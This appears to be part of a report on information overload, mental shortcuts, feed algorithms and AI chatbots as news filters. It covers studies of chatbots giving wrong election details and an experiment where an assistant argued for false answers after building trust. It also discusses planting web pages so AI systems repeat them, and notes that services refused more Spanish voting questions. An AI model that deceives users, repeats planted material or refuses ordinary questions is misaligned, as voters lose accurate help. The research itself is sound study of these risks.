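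The deadline reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%, or about one extra mistake in 32 headlines. People with the deadline were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but both groups had about the same bias towards calling headlines false. The effect is small, but the deadline put little pressure on people, since those in a pilot study without one typically took only 6.9 seconds. A much shorter limit might reduce accuracy more.

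In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) used a memory task without a deadline. They asked 634 people at Chilean universities, nearly all of them students, to judge 32 headlines about COVID-19. For half the headlines, participants had to keep a five-digit number in mind while judging. This took effort, since they remembered fewer digits and answered more slowly. But they accepted 9.2% of false headlines with the task and 8.4% without it, a difference well within what chance could produce, and their discernment and response bias stayed about the same.

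This might mean that deadlines matter and memory load does not, but participants may also have protected their accuracy by taking longer when the task was harder. They spent 8.7 seconds on each headline instead of 8.0. An overloaded person often can't take that extra time. The headlines were also easy for these students, with a *d′* of about 2.8, which left little room to see an effect, as Puebla and colleagues acknowledge. Participants' existing beliefs predicted their mistakes better than memory load did. Those who believed more in pseudoscience tended to accept more false headlines, with a correlation of 0.40.

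In all three experiments, participants judged a series of headlines in one sitting, unlike people who read news on their phones between other activities. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, followed 110 students at the University of Konstanz for two weeks. Three times a day, each student received a smartphone notification soon after the German broadcaster *Tagesschau* or the BBC published a story. The notification led to the original text, or to a paraphrase or false version written by an OpenAI model. On a random half of occasions, the text disappeared after seven seconds, but students could then take as long as they wanted to judge it.

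Students rated each story's accuracy from 1 to 5. The time limit raised their average rating of false news by 0.22 points and made no significant difference to true news. The gap between the ratings of true and false news shrank by about a quarter, from 1.09 points to 0.82. Memory may explain some of this, because without the limit the text stayed on the screen while students answered. They also learned after each rating whether the story was true, which may have made them more careful than usual. Even so, the result makes it less likely that haste has this effect only in online experiments.

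### The case for stubbornness

In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at France's national research centre, the CNRS, disputes the assumption behind much of this research, that people become easier to influence when they think less. Mercier thinks that early humans responded to few kinds of message and their descendants became open to many more, which was safe only because they also became better at checking them. Other primates still respond to a narrow range of signals, and adult chimpanzees don't understand pointing even where its meaning seems obvious. He rejects the common view that humans began gullible and gradually acquired better defences against liars, so that anything that disables the defences makes them gullible again.

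He compares this with diet. A koala eats only eucalyptus leaves and has little need to judge unfamiliar food. Rats and humans will try almost anything, so they must be careful. By this reasoning, people who lose the ability to check messages would go back to accepting only those that fit what they already believe, and become "not more gullible but more stubborn".

Mercier examines past attempts to influence people by disabling or bypassing thought. During the Korean War, American prisoners suffered sleep deprivation and other mistreatment that many Americans later saw as brainwashing. Only 23 of about 4,400 went to China afterwards, and Mercier doubts that any of them were real converts, since they had reason to fear a court martial at home. Experiments have also failed to show that messages too brief to notice meaningfully affect what viewers do.

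In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Mercier applies the argument to abundant information. People who receive many messages often can't tell where a message comes from or argue with its sender, so it makes sense for them to ignore most of what contradicts their views. He thinks the main harm today is that people reject accurate information, because those who refuse vaccines, for example, have usually heard the correct account somewhere.

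Suppose that 90 of every 100 headlines are true. The readers in the first row of the table would reject 27 true headlines and believe 4 false ones. If overload made them more sceptical, as in the last row, they would reject 36 true headlines and believe 3 false ones. A study that counted only false beliefs would record an improvement, even though the readers would believe just one fewer false headline and reject nine more true ones.

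Mercier has stronger evidence that people resist unwelcome ideas than about what happens when they are busy. A prisoner who refuses to become a communist has strong reasons to refuse even after a sleepless night, but a reader may have no opinion about a plausible headline. Porot and Mandelbaum agree that people can be vigilant, but say vigilance is only one part of how belief works. If rejecting a claim takes effort, distraction should weaken vigilance.

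The headline experiments partly test whether pressure makes people fall back on their prior beliefs. If it does, people under pressure should reject more headlines that clash with their politics. Bago and colleagues compared hurried answers with those of people who had never been under pressure. In the hurried answers, belief in true headlines that clashed with people's politics was lower, as Mercier would predict, but belief in false ones was higher, when it should have been lower too. Sultan and colleagues' participants were sceptical on the whole, which fits Mercier's general view, but the deadline did not make them more sceptical. Pressure mostly made these readers worse at telling true headlines from false ones, which neither Mercier's theory nor Gilbert's would predict.

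### Too little time and too much to read

The best supported of these effects is that short time limits make people worse at telling true claims from false ones. Three studies with different methods found this, although the effect was modest in each. The evidence that memory load alone makes people accept falsehoods is much weaker, because Gilbert's results depended on the kind of statement and the answers participants could choose from, and later experiments did not always replicate them. None of the most prominent studies found the large, general rise in belief that a simple reading of the Spinozan theory would suggest.

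A large volume of information also differs from a time limit or a second task because readers can ignore some of it. Suppose a woman has ten minutes for the news, enough to spend 30 seconds on each of 20 headlines. If she tries to judge 100, she has six seconds for each, as in Sultan and colleagues' experiment. If she instead reads 20 carefully and ignores the other 80, her discernment might not suffer, but her beliefs would depend on which 20 she saw. If the correction of a false story were among the other 80, she could go on believing the story without having misjudged anything she read.

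Participants in the experiments saw one claim at a time and had to respond to it, so the results cannot show how people behave when they can skip, postpone or stop. Experiments that vary the number of false posts come closer to that situation.

More information can even improve judgment when it bears on the claim. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* reports a series of preregistered experiments in which people told true news from false more accurately when they had the full article rather than just the headline and opening lines. Information about the source also helped. But encouraging people to search online increased their belief in both true and false news. In signal detection terms, that is closer to a change in response bias than to a gain in discernment. Someone who searches for more about a doubtful story may therefore end up more convinced of it,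 even with plenty of time.

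## The shortcuts people use and how they are exploited

Outside the laboratory, people have some choice about how to handle a surplus of information. In the early 1960s the American psychologist James G. Miller listed seven ways in which they do so. A woman who returns from holiday to 600 emails might use all of them:

- Omission: she misses some messages altogether, in no particular pattern.
- Error: she reads too fast and puts Tuesday's meeting in her diary for Thursday.
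- Queuing: she leaves the long messages until the weekend.
- Filtering: she reads everything from her manager and nothing from mailing lists.
- Approximation: she skims a ten-page proposal and replies that it looks fine.
- Multiple channels: she asks a colleague to deal with half the messages.
- Escape: she closes the laptop and goes for a walk.

Miller suspected that overload provokes similar defences at every level of life, from single cells to societies. In 1953 Brock, Coombs and Eccles sent electrical pulses into a motor neuron of a cat. The cell responded to every pulse at 28 a second, but only to every second pulse at 42 and every fourth at 91. This pattern resembles omission. People can also choose what to drop. When Donald Broadbent read different digits into each of his listeners' ears, they could follow both at a slow pace but increasingly attended to one ear as the pace rose.

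Although a manipulator can make omissions and errors more frequent, he can't easily choose which message the woman will miss. But filtering and queuing follow rules, and someone who learns the rules can exploit them, for instance by writing under her manager's name. *The experience of mobile information overload* describes a scheme by Wilson (1995) that sorts incoming items into four levels: deal with now, follow up later, file, and discard. A fraudster who marks a fake invoice "overdue" is trying to move it to the top level so that she pays it before checking it.

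To filter or approximate, people need a quick way to judge what deserves attention or belief. They often rely on familiarity, popularity, signs of expertise and the feeling of having understood. They may also count the arguments on each side, or let a feed or chatbot make the selection.

### Familiarity

People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read trivia statements during a task such as sorting them by topic, and later judge whether those statements and some new ones are true. Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies in 2010 and found that repetition raised truth ratings by about half a standard deviation. In three later experiments at the University of Mannheim, participants called 57% to 61% of repeated statements true, compared with 48% to 52% of new ones.

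People are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before. The usual explanation is that repetition makes the claim easier to take in, and people treat this ease as a sign of truth. They are also more likely to believe a statement in a legible font. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen cites Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that ease is a good guide to truth where true claims outnumber false ones.

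Suppose that 80 of 100 claims are true, and that a person has heard half of the true ones but only a fifth of the false ones. She will recognise 40 true claims and 4 false ones, so a familiar claim has a 91% chance of being true. If a propagandist then repeats the existing false claims, without adding new ones, until she has heard four-fifths of them, she will recognise 40 true claims and 16 false ones. A familiar claim now has a 71% chance of being true and an unfamiliar one a 91% chance, so familiarity has become a sign that a claim is less likely to be true.

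Knowledge only partly protects people from this effect. The Mannheim participants showed it even for easy statements, though less than for difficult ones. Implausibility limits the effect more. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found in 2018 that a single earlier exposure made false headlines seem more accurate, but repeating a statement as absurd as "The earth is a perfect square" did not make it seem more accurate.

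Overload seems to add little to the effect of each repetition. The Mannheim experiments gave some participants about a second or less for each answer, and repetition influenced them no more than it influenced people with unlimited time (0.45 standard deviations against 0.54, a difference that chance could explain). Unlike the deadlines in the headline experiments, these short deadlines did not make people worse at telling true trivia from false, perhaps because recalling a fact takes less time than thinking through a news story. Garcia-Marques and colleagues did find a slightly smaller effect among people who were trying to be accurate and had nothing else to remember. Overloaded people may still rely on familiarity more often because they look fewer things up.

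Repetition can also affect beliefs about claims that people have not seen before. In *Illusory implications*, Mikell and Powell (2025) told people that some of the statements they would see were false, then showed them false statements such as "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986". People who had seen this statement were later less inclined to believe the true claim that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Familiarity alone should make related statements seem truer, so the fall in belief suggests that people had partly accepted the falsehood and reasoned from it.

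The effect appeared in all three experiments, but it was small. In the last, with 475 people, the estimate was 0.14 on the statistical model's scale, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.27. The main test in the first experiment also did not show the ordinary illusory truth effect, which is odd because that effect is well established. Still, if the finding holds up, an advertiser or propagandist who repeats a claim may also lead people to believe somewhat more in what follows from it.

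### Popularity

Following a crowd works well when its members judge for themselves. Suppose eleven diners choose independently between two restaurants, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one. The majority will pick the better one about 75% of the time. If one diner chooses and the other ten follow, the crowded restaurant is the better one only 60% of the time, although it looks more popular.

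In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested how fake votes affected later voting on a social news site. They gave randomly chosen comments one positive vote as soon as they appeared. This made the next reader 32% more likely to add another and raised the comments' final scores by 25% on average. A fake negative vote had no such lasting effect, because other readers corrected it. The experiment measured votes, which take little effort, rather than beliefs, but it shows how easily one fake vote can lead other people to add real ones.

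Popularity also measures only part of what people want from information. Nguyen points out in *Hostile Epistemology* that likes, retweets and follows don't measure whether a post informed anyone or helped people understand each other. Someone who reads only the most popular posts will miss accurate but dull ones, even if nobody has bought votes.

### Signs of expertise

A patient cannot check an immunologist's reasoning without learning immunology, so he relies on a lab coat, a university post or an assured manner. This usually works, because hospitals and universities exclude most impostors. However, he misses the advice of people who know the subject but lack the title.

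Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman showed in 1981 that people rely on such signs more when they have less reason to think. They played students a recorded case for compulsory final exams and attributed it to either a school class or a national commission on higher education. Students who believed their own university might introduce the exams the following year responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who believed the change was ten years away responded mainly to the source. The experiment varied motivation rather than workload, but a person with forty documents to read also has little reason to think hard about most of them.

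Nguyen argues that nobody can make the shortcut of trusting experts secure. People can check which institution vetted an expert, but they then have to decide which institutions to trust, and an impostor can set up an institution with a dignified name. Making experts explain themselves to the public helps expose corruption, but their real reasons may be too technical for the public to follow. Experts then have to offer simpler reasons that aren't the true ones, or do only what they can easily justify.

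Even genuine institutions rely on signs that people can exploit. In *Trust, Expertise and Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen and Brennan discuss a computer model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which less rigorous scientists get more positive results and therefore publish more. They win the best jobs, younger scientists imitate them, and the quality of research falls quickly. The model shows that this could happen without fraud, but it doesn't measure how far it has happened. People who trust a scientist because of a long list of publications rely on the same sign as hiring committees, so they can be misled in the same way.

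### The feeling of having understood

People use familiarity, popularity and expertise to decide what to believe. They also need to know when to stop investigating. Nguyen lists things he failed to check in one week: a new brand of vitamins for his children, the background of a doctor at a walk-in clinic, and whether his university's updated spreadsheet calculated grades correctly. Nobody can check everything like this, so people need a rough signal that they have thought about something enough for now.

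Nguyen proposes that the feeling of clarity is one signal people use to decide when to stop thinking about a question. Confusion prompts them to keep thinking, while the sense that everything fits together lets them move on. The signal is useful because real understanding usually produces that sense. But a false account can produce it too, and people will then stop thinking before they find the flaws.

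A manipulator designing such an account would imitate the feeling of understanding. Scattered facts should suddenly fit together, and the believer should then be able to explain new events quickly and pass the explanations on. The manipulator can leave out awkward facts that an honest writer would have to include. Nguyen compares this to his mother's view that fast food could taste better than her cooking because its makers did not have to care about nutrition. The account also doesn't have to withstand a full investigation if it satisfies people before they begin one.

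His main example is the conspiracy theory. He draws on a study by Kathleen Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who presented politics as a struggle between his own side and a malevolent elite. Listeners who accepted this could immediately explain almost any disagreement, and had a reason to distrust journalists and scientists who might have shown them their mistakes. The flat-earth filmmaker Mark Sargent described the reward as "a better handle on life and the universe".

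Clarity can mislead people even when no one is trying to manipulate them. A university may reduce "student success" to a weighted average of graduation rates, graduation speed and later employment, because administrators need figures they can compare. The formula makes decisions easier to explain, so staff may stop asking whether it measures what students need.

Nguyen presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. There is good evidence that people overestimate their understanding. Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 that people rated their grasp of everyday devices such as zips and toilets lower after trying to explain how they worked. It is less certain that the feeling of clarity makes people stop inquiring. Many conspiracy theorists do research for years, and Nguyen would have to say that they have stopped questioning the central story while they go on collecting details.

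### Whether to blame the believer

Nguyen calls his approach hostile epistemology, the study of how features of the environment exploit the limits of human thinking. An environment can be hostile without anyone intending harm, as Mars is to humans. A food company that keeps whichever recipe sells best may exploit its customers' appetite for sugar without planning to.

The philosopher Quassim Cassam puts more weight on the believer's character. He studies intellectual vices, which he defines as traits, attitudes or ways of thinking that "systematically obstruct the gaining, keeping or sharing of knowledge". His example is Oliver, who thinks that government agents carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. Reputable studies have refuted this, so Cassam thinks that Oliver should have known better, and that the best explanation for his belief is that he is gullible, cynical and prejudiced.

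Nguyen accepts that such vices exist, but he wants to look at the environment first. Even a careful person has to use shortcuts, so having a weak point is not in itself a fault. Oliver may also be choosing whom to trust in the same way as everyone else. Nguyen relies on universities, science journalists and the American Medical Association to identify sound experts, and Oliver may rely on a body that has successfully imitated them. People have a duty to revise their shortcuts when they see signs of error, but a manipulator can hide those signs. Nguyen adds that observers often mistake the effects of circumstances for character flaws, as when they dismiss women's justified anger as oversensitivity.

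Cassam could reply that millions of people have come across the same theories about 11 September and rejected them. Oliver's character could explain the difference, but so could the people he already trusted when he first heard the theory. His story alone isn't enough to tell which.

An experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla partly separates the influence of character from that of environment. In September 2020 they paid some regular viewers of Fox News to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week. These viewers changed some of their beliefs about COVID-19 and the election campaign, although their characters presumably stayed the same. When the payments ended, most went back to Fox News and the effects largely faded. What people watch therefore influences what they believe, as Nguyen's view requires, but people also partly choose their own environment, so Cassam's view may still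 be partly right.

### When simple rules win

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks shortcuts deserve more respect than either philosopher gives them. He argues that a simple rule that suits its environment can be both quicker and more accurate than a fuller analysis. He calls such rules fast and frugal heuristics.

One shortcut, "take the best", chooses between two options by checking one fact at a time, starting with the most reliable. To judge which of two German cities is larger, a person might first ask whether either is the capital. If neither is, she asks whether only one has a team in the top football league. As soon as a fact favours one city, she chooses that city and ignores the remaining facts.

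Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999), in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, compared this rule, take the best, with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the facts together. They used 20 sets of real data, on subjects such as house prices and school dropout rates. On the data used to set up both methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take the best 75%. On new cases, regression fell to 68% and take the best only to 71%, although take the best used an average of 2.4 facts and regression used 7.7. Regression lost more accuracy because it had fitted chance patterns in the original data too closely.

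This result depends on the facts being as informative in new cases as they were in the old ones. Having a football team can remain a useful sign of a city's size because cities don't acquire teams to look bigger. Sellers and propagandists, however, can find out which facts people rely on and change them. A rule that stops at the first fact favoring one option is especially vulnerable, because they need to fake only that fact.

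When shopping for alcohol, Nguyen assumes that a better-designed label means a worse drink, because many new brands spend their effort on marketing. The rule saves time, though it made him miss an excellent local rye whose distiller had an artist in the family. If enough customers adopted it, marketing firms would start designing plain labels. Some food companies have already exploited a similar rule. Shoppers learned to avoid products with sugar near the top of the ingredient list, so the companies used several kinds of sugar, each in an amount small enough to appear further down.

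Nguyen concludes that people and manipulators are in an endless arms race. He came to distrust professional talks, and then noticed propaganda that imitated amateurs speaking into a webcam. But some cues are much harder to fake than others. A false claim to build good bridges, for example, is hard to keep up once the bridges fall down. Nguyen notes that manipulators do better where there is no such test, as with moral claims or complicated social questions. The rule Simon's father taught him, never to sign in the presence of a salesman, is also fairly hard to exploit, because it does not depend on anything the salesman says or wears.

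### Withdrawal

Someone who gives up on judging the news can avoid it, a form of Miller's escape. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which covered 48 markets, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. Among those who did, 39% said news worsened their mood, and 31% said the amount of it wore them out. Overload is only one reason for avoidance, and many of these people avoid only certain subjects, or avoid news only at certain times of day.

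Avoiding information can be a reasonable response to manipulation. In *Cost Benefit Analysis of Online Harms*, Markeviciute (2025) interviewed Ukrainians about how they dealt with disinformation after Russia's 2022 invasion, and used their answers to calibrate a mathematical model in which people weigh the value of accurate information against the mental and emotional effort of verifying it. More disinformation did not consistently lead to more checking. Some people relied on shortcuts or checked only certain items, and others withdrew to protect themselves from strain. The interviews can't show how common each response is, but they suggest that withdrawal isn't just laziness.

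Avoiding information protects people who already know what they need to know, but it puts those who still need a particular fact at risk. Someone who has chosen a candidate and read the evacuation plan loses little by skipping the evening's commentary, and escapes the repetition that makes false claims seem truer. *COVID-19 risk groups and their strategies for navigating information overload*, a study from Chile, warns that people who avoid health information may base their decisions on incomplete information, and those at high risk from the disease have the most to lose from that.

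People who avoid the news still hear some of it from relatives, friends and group chats, so they may come to depend on whoever in their circle still follows it and has the strongest opinions. What they miss also depends on how they withdraw. A woman who mutes one subject still gets everything else, but if she switches off her phone to escape the war news, she may also miss a warning not to drink the tap water.

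## Leaving selection to feeds and AI assistants

Miller's list of responses to overload included using more channels, as when the woman with 600 emails asks a colleague to deal with half of them. People now leave much of this work to software. A social media feed shows a user a few dozen of the thousands of posts available, and a chatbot that searches the web may condense a dozen pages into three paragraphs. Both pass Simon's test for a useful filter because they take in much more than they give out, but anyone who influences the filter also influences which information its users don't see.

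### Where someone could tilt the result

Suppose a father asks a chatbot which car seat to buy. The system collects pages that might help, ranks them, summarises those near the top and presents an answer with links. A feed works in much the same way but usually shows the posts instead of a summary. The company that runs the system can influence every step, and other people can influence most of them. The table gives examples of what each could do, though not all are common.

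| Step | The operator | An advertiser | An outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Leaves out certain websites | Pays for the system to include its product pages | Publishes pages that match questions people are likely to ask |
| Ranking | Favours whatever keeps people using the service | Buys a high position | Uses fake accounts to make a product look popular |
| Summarising | Tells the model to stress or omit certain points | Pays for a favourable mention | Words a page so that the model will repeat its claims |
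| Presenting | Puts warnings below a long answer | Pays for a "buy" button beside its product | Gives a website an official-sounding name, which then appears as the source |

Interference with an early step is hard to notice later. If the system never collects the one crash test that a popular seat failed, it can rank and summarise the remaining pages fairly and still recommend that seat.

The father's choice of search terms can also skew the results. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined this in 21 studies, using systems including Google, ChatGPT and an AI-powered version of Bing. People's existing beliefs influence their search terms, and the systems return results that fit those terms narrowly. The combination limits how much people change their minds. Someone who searches for the dangers of coffee will mostly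 read about dangers, even if nobody has tampered with the results. This may be one reason encouraging people to search online made them more likely to believe false news as well as true news.

### The order of search results

Search engines usually put useful pages first, so people treat a high position as a sign of quality. Epstein and Robertson, in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, tested whether someone could use this habit to change votes. In five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, they biased the ranking of search results towards one candidate.

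In a later replication, Epstein and Robertson (2016) found that biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 39.0%, almost the same as in a comparable experiment from the original study. This figure is the percentage increase in the number of people who preferred the candidate favoured by the rankings. If 100 out of 200 people preferred her before searching, a 39% shift means that 139 did afterwards.

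Alerting people to the bias reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more forceful alert reduced it to 13.8%. People who saw the alerts clicked on more of the lower results and spent longer reading them, so the alerts protected them partly by getting them to do more of the work that the ranking was supposed to save. Only alternating results that favoured each candidate removed the effect completely.

These participants were undecided. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) extended the method to three topics unrelated to elections, with 1,137 Americans, and again screened out people with strong opinions. Undecided people are the ones a campaign would most like to reach, but they are also the easiest to influence. Epstein was the first author of all these studies, so they do not independently confirm one another. Real voters also hear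 about candidates from many sources over months, which should make any single search less important.

### Changing real feeds

Experiments on social media can avoid some of these problems by changing what people see on accounts they already use. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, studied 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X offered two feeds. One showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The other used an algorithm to reorder posts and add some from other accounts. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

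The two feeds contained very different material. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the algorithmic one. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and entertainment accounts' share from 42.4% to 51.6%. The algorithm also showed somewhat more conservative posts, and mostly showed users what was already popular. The average post in its feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological feed.

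Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users' views on some current issues more conservative. For example, 25.2% of those who moved thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

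Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, and some users started following them. The chronological feed shows posts from everyone a user follows, so the activists' posts kept appearing after the algorithm was turned off. This could explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found that switching off the algorithm did not affect political attitudes. A user who becomes suspicious of a feed may therefore be unable to undo its influence by changing one setting.

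One weakness of comparing the two directions, however, is that people on the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, the algorithmic feed. They may differ from other users in ways that Gauthier and colleagues could not measure. The chronological group also had only about 1,200 people, and attitudes seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment with a much narrower change. The participants were 1,256 X users who installed a browser extension during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model scored political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved posts with at least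 four of these features further down some users' feeds and added such posts to others'.

Users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with intervals from close to zero to more than 4 degrees. Anger and sadness also changed while people used the feed, but these changes had disappeared by the final survey. Afterwards, 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. They viewed an average of 158 posts a day, and few people could tell which posts were missing from a list that long.

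The effect might have worn off or grown over more than a week. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a similar experiment for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. They divided 9,386 people between the platforms' usual rankings and five alternatives. One alternative promoted curious or compassionate posts, and another added stories from 95 credible news sources chosen to match each user's interests.

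Taken together, the alternatives reduced the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge or well-being, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people could still see the ordinary rankings on their phones, which probably made the effect smaller.

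These field experiments found much smaller effects than the search experiments. People with firm opinions and several other sources of news do not change their vote because an algorithm moves some posts. Even so, the company that runs a feed can shift millions of people slightly in the same direction without most of them noticing. The experiments did not vary how much people had to read, so they cannot show whether overload makes users easier to influence.

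### Asking a chatbot

A feed shows the posts it has selected, but a chatbot usually replaces its sources with a summary, so its users see even less of the original material. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026 in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. About four in ten used them to search for information.

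Voters have to decide by a fixed date, and elections produce more material than most of them want to read. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that voters use chatbots as nonpartisan researchers, partly to get past a "dizzying array of political literature" and advertising. Some also ask whom to vote for, and in one case from Los Angeles, Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a City Council member. Tech Policy Press reports that before the UK's local elections in May, nearly 5% of voters had already used a chatbot to help them decide, and one in seven were open to doing so. It lists influence from advertisers among the risks.

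Getting the date or place of a vote wrong is a more basic failure, and easier to test. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a study that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned for the American midterm elections. The study covered 63 close races and seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording was close to what voters type.

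In an October sample, 13.9% of AI assistants' answers about how to vote were outdated or factually wrong, and 5.9% of all answers could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer out of three, Copilot in one out of four and ChatGPT in one out of ten. Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. Accuracy depended more on which service a voter asked than on the question.

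When asked voting questions in Spanish, the services refused to answer, returned an error or gave no answer in 32% of cases, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal is safer than a wrong date, but it leaves voters to search through the material they were trying to avoid.

The *Washington Post* article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses in every American county. In 48% of cases, the chatbot did not say which congressional district the address was in. When it did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about one guide in nine gave voters the wrong district and therefore the wrong candidates. ChatGPT also listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

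Most guides included a warning that they might be wrong or a suggestion to check with the state. But this often came below hundreds of words of confident detail, where a reader in a hurry was likely to miss it.

### Whether people learn to distrust it

Bad advice would do less harm if people stopped following assistants that often gave it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that tested whether people do stop. Psychology students answered difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. For the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the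 student.

In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of those whose assistant had always been right adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those whose assistant had always been wrong. In the second experiment, nobody told the students whether they were right, and the corresponding figures were nearly equal, at 90% and 89%.

Students were unsure about the fifth question in these experiments, and Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40% of them would have changed their answer by chance. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a stricter test. Its last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a false answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded.

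| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance, so without feedback, four wrong answers did not measurably reduce students' trust in the assistant. Feedback also made students whose assistant had been reliable more willing to give up a correct answer when the assistant was finally wrong. Someone who wanted to deceive people through an assistant could therefore give them good advice for months, then lie to them when an important decision came up.

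Students noticed some falsehoods. In their first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, 84% of those who disagreed with it changed their minds when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. In the second experiment, students rated the assistant that was always wrong as less accurate than the one that was always right, but they didn't rely on it any less. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and falls only when people see evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

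Real assistants are not normally instructed to argue for a false answer, and people outside the experiment can look things up, which the students were not supposed to do. But people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and may never learn whether the answer was right. For example, a voter who chose a candidate because of a misleading summary of her policies probably won't find out that it was misleading.

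### Planting material for the system to find

An outsider who can't change an AI assistant's instructions may still be able to change what it reads. Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, argues that manipulators may target the sources that AI systems retrieve and summarise, as well as human readers. If enough of that material is contaminated, even an accurate summary of it will be misleading. Scala analyses this risk but does not measure it.

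The *Washington Post* reporters came across something similar by accident in their test. When they asked ChatGPT for a guide to an address in Burke County, Georgia, it cited myvotega.com, a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site had put the county in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the mistake. The man who runs the site told them he was surprised, since he was "just a guy with a laptop", and he corrected the error.

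He was not trying to mislead anyone, but someone who was could easily have used the same method. It probably worked because few websites list which district covers a particular county in Georgia. Thousands of pages explain who is running for president, so one false page about that would have much more competition. Planted material is therefore most likely to affect the answers to questions that few reliable sources cover, such as those about a minor candidate, a local bond measure or a rumour only a few hours old.

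Gardner provides some evidence on which sources reach voters through AI assistants. Local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of citations, and social media only 6%. When researchers asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates, the share from reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%, while local news rose to 31%. Partisan outlets also gained, but still supplied only 8.3%. An attacker can therefore move people away from encyclopedias by getting them to ask about an accusation, without planting any content, though most of the assistant's citations will still not be partisan. Operators can also restrict a source, as they did in October, when the services sharply reduced their use of social media, particularly Instagram.

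Other tests found much higher rates of bad answers. The newsletter Anchor Change describes an assessment by the company Forum AI, in which experts, including the newsletter's author, judged more than 12,500 chatbot answers and found a material flaw in 90% of those about the midterms. These flaws included factual errors, a clear partisan lean and citations to foreign state-controlled outlets, so the measure is much broader than that of Gardner's researchers, who found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites tests by NewsGuard in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers to prompts about the news in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

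Neither figure measures how many of the bad answers came from pages written for chatbots to find. A chatbot may cite a state broadcaster because a propagandist planned it, or just because the broadcaster had a page on the subject. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare answers with and without the planted pages. Citation counts also don't measure how much a page contributed to the answer, or whether the chatbot mentioned it to correct it.

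### What a filter saves and what checking it costs

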